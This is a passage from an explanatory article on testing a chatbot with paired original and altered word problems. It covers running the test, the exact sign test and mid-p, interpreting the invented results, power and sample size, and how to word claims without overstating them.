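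Li and colleagues checked their pairs more strictly, with five raters for each version and two auditors who compared the versions side by side. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Their original plan also set a minimum score for how natural the wording sounded, but this would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria, so they lowered it before giving any model the questions and recorded the change. A tester who finds a similar flaw can do the same.

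### Running the test

The plan specifies the exact model, its settings and the prompt, which is only the question. Memory and tools are off. The tester asks each of the 80 questions once, in random order, and starts a new conversation for each because a chatbot that has just solved the original might reuse its method on the twin.

With an API, a short script can do this in minutes and record which model replied. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the script stopped if the responding model's name didn't match the plan. The temperature should stay at its usual value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that lowering it to get steadier answers changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall score less precise.

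A reply counts as correct only if the last age or number of years the chatbot gives as its answer matches the key. Refusals and replies with two answers count as wrong, and the tester lists them separately. The tester also notes whether the equations are right and whether a wrong answer to a twin would have been right for the original.

### Fourteen pairs against two

The chatbot gets 36 of the 40 originals right (90%) and 24 of the twins (60%). Sorted by pair, the results are:

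| | Twin right | Twin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 22 | 14 |
| **Original wrong** | 2 | 2 |

The two people solved all 80 problems. In 11 of the 14 pairs where the chatbot solved only the original, it answered the twin with the original's answer.

Whether luck could explain the gap depends only on the 16 pairs where the two versions came out differently. The other 24 favour neither version, so they carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it. If changing the fact made no difference to the chatbot, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test, calculates how often 16 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2.

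There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely sequences of 16 tosses. One has no tails, 16 have one and 120 have two. Counting the splits that are equally uneven in the other direction doubles the total:

p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 ≈ 0.004.

A split this uneven would therefore occur by luck about four times in a thousand (*p* = 0.004). In a spreadsheet, the formula is `=2*BINOM.DIST(2,16,0.5,TRUE)`. Because *p* is below the 5% threshold, the claim fails. *p* is not the probability that the chatbot reasons, and it doesn't measure the size of the gap. If the same 16 differing pairs had come from 400 pairs instead of 40, *p* would be identical but the gap would be 3 percentage points instead of 30.

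An interval for the gap, calculated from the two success rates, runs from about 11 to 47 points, so the true gap could be modest or very large. Bowyer and colleagues provide free software for a method suited to paired comparisons this small.

Statisticians disagree about the exact test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider it too cautious and prefer a version called mid-*p*, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's *p*-value. Here mid-*p* gives 0.002, which doesn't change the conclusion, but the choice can matter in a close case. In one medical study that they reanalyse, seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gives 0.07 and mid-*p* gives 0.04. A tester should choose between them in the plan.

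### What the pairing adds

The totals alone, 36 and 24, don't determine how strong the evidence is. They could have come from any of these results:

| Both right | Only the original | Only the twin | Neither | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 22 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.012 |

In the first row, the chatbot also fails the twin of every original it fails, which reduces the noise in the comparison. Miller recommends pairing for this reason. Pairing makes little difference in the invented results because success on the original hardly predicted success on the twin. A test that ignored the pairs would also give about 0.004.

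The pairs still help interpret the result. Of the 36 pairs in which the chatbot solved the original, it also solved the twin in 22. The screenshot shows a solved original, so 22 in 36, or 61%, is the best estimate of how often the chatbot would cope with a changed fact after a similar success.

They also make it possible to check what the result depends on. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) cautions that a significant difference may come from a handful of questions. In this test, if five of the 14 pairs were faulty, the split would be 9 to 2 and *p* would rise to 0.07.

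Another risk is that the 14 pairs come from only one or two kinds of change. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the error of one well-known reading test. Suppose that more pairs favour the original than the twin for seven of the eight kinds of change, and that the eighth is tied. A sign test on the seven kinds gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016. This is weaker evidence than p = 0.004, but it still suggests that the weakness isn't confined to one kind of change.

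### The same gap with other explanations

The scores would mean something else if the checks had come out differently.

**The solvers also fail the twins.** Suppose the two people misread many of the twins, and the rule for dropping pairs removes nine of the 14. The split is then 5 to 2, with *p* about 0.45. The test no longer shows that changing the fact affected the chatbot's performance, so the tester needs clearer twins. The result doesn't show that the chatbot reasons either, because people can also fall back on a familiar recipe.

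**The errors are arithmetic slips.** Suppose ten of the 14 wrong twins have correct equations above a wrong sum. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* separates turning a story into operations from carrying them out, and counts only the first step as reasoning. If the tester scores the equations instead of the answers, the split becomes 4 to 2, with *p* about 0.69. If slips happened at a steady rate, they should affect as many originals as twins, so this result would also suggest that the twins' arithmetic was harder after all.

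**Thinking mode removes the gap.** Suppose the tester repeats all 80 questions with thinking mode on, and the chatbot gets 39 originals and 38 twins right. The weakness then comes from running the model with thinking mode off, because the same model can use the changed fact with it on. A sign test can compare the two modes twin by twin. If 14 twins go from wrong to right with thinking mode on and none go from right to wrong, the test gives *p* of about 0.0001. A small gap may remain, because 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate from 83% to 99%.

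| Result | Explanations still standing |
|---|---|
| Originals and twins both high | The chatbot uses the facts, or it has learned a recipe for each version |
| Twins lower; wrong answers match the originals | It follows a familiar recipe, or it takes the changed fact for a mistake in the question |
| Twins lower; wrong answers scattered | It notices the change but can't handle it reliably, or the twins are harder |
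| Twins lower for the chatbot and for people | The twins are unclear or harder; a recipe remains possible |
| Both low by about the same amount | Arithmetic slips, or little ability with such problems |
| Originals lower than twins | It expects a changed fact, perhaps after training on altered problems |
| Gap only with thinking mode off | It can use the facts but needs written steps to do so reliably |

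The invented results fit the second row, which has two possible explanations. A tester could distinguish between them by adding a sentence to Nora's twin that makes the change unmistakable, such as "Compare her age then with Ben's age today."

The recipe explanation also has to account for the 24 twins that the chatbot solved. The chatbot may have recipes for some kinds of change, or it may use the facts on only some attempts. Running each twin ten times would help distinguish these possibilities, because a missing recipe should produce the same failure nearly every time.

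### Smaller gaps need more pairs

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true rates were the same as in the invented results, a test with 40 pairs would have a power of about 86%. If the true gap were 10 points, with 15% of pairs right only on the original and 5% only on the twin, the power would be about 17%.

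A test this small would also exaggerate a true gap of 10 points whenever the result was significant, because with 40 pairs the smallest significant result is 6 to 0, a gap of 15 points. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found this problem in published work. One language test with 147 questions could reliably detect only improvements of about 5 points or more, but the improvements papers reported on it averaged 1.7 points.

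To find the number of pairs needed, let *g* be the gap and *q* the share of pairs that come out differently. A formula in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a software manual, then gives, for 80% power at the 5% level,

N ≈ (1.96 √q + 0.84 √(q − g²))² / g².

If the chatbot solves only the twin in 5% of pairs, as in the invented results, this works out as:

| True gap | Pairs that differ | Pairs needed |
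|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 40% | 33 |
| 20 points | 30% | 57 |
| 15 points | 25% | 85 |
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |
| 5 points | 15% | 469 |

The formula uses an approximation, and the exact test needs a few more pairs. In Fagerland and colleagues' comparisons, it needed 4 more pairs for a gap of 35 points and 10 more for a gap of 15. The free program G\*Power can also do the calculation, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

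Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly three times as many pairs here, so a test that one person can write in a day is suitable only for large gaps. Asking each question several times helps up to a point. In an example from Miller, a comparison on 198 questions could detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

The tester can also keep the 80 problems private and run the same plan on the chatbot's next version, since nobody can adjust a test to suit a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its whole procedure in March 2026 and then applied it to six models released afterwards.

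### What to publish

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) asks researchers neither to overstate nor to underplay what AI systems can do. Li and colleagues describe their own claims as behavioural, meaning that they concern how answers change and not what happens inside the model. On that standard, a careful person who had run only the main test, with thinking mode off, could publish these three sentences, adding the model's full name and the date:

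- "With thinking mode off, the chatbot solved 36 of 40 new age problems, but only 24 of 40 versions in which one changed fact altered the answer."
- "It solved only the original in 14 pairs and only the changed version in 2 (exact sign test, p = 0.004), while two people solved all 80 problems."
- "In 11 of those 14 pairs it gave the original problem's answer, which suggests that it often applied a familiar method without using the changed fact."

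These three would overclaim:

- "It solved 90% of problems it had never seen, so it understands algebra." This leaves out the twins, where the same chatbot scored 60%.
- "It solved 60% of the changed problems, so 60% of its answers come from reasoning." A right answer to a twin may come from another recipe, and a wrong one may be a slip.
- "It failed when one fact changed, which proves that chatbots only match patterns." The chatbot solved both versions in 22 of the 40 pairs, and the test covered one chatbot, one setting and one kind of problem.
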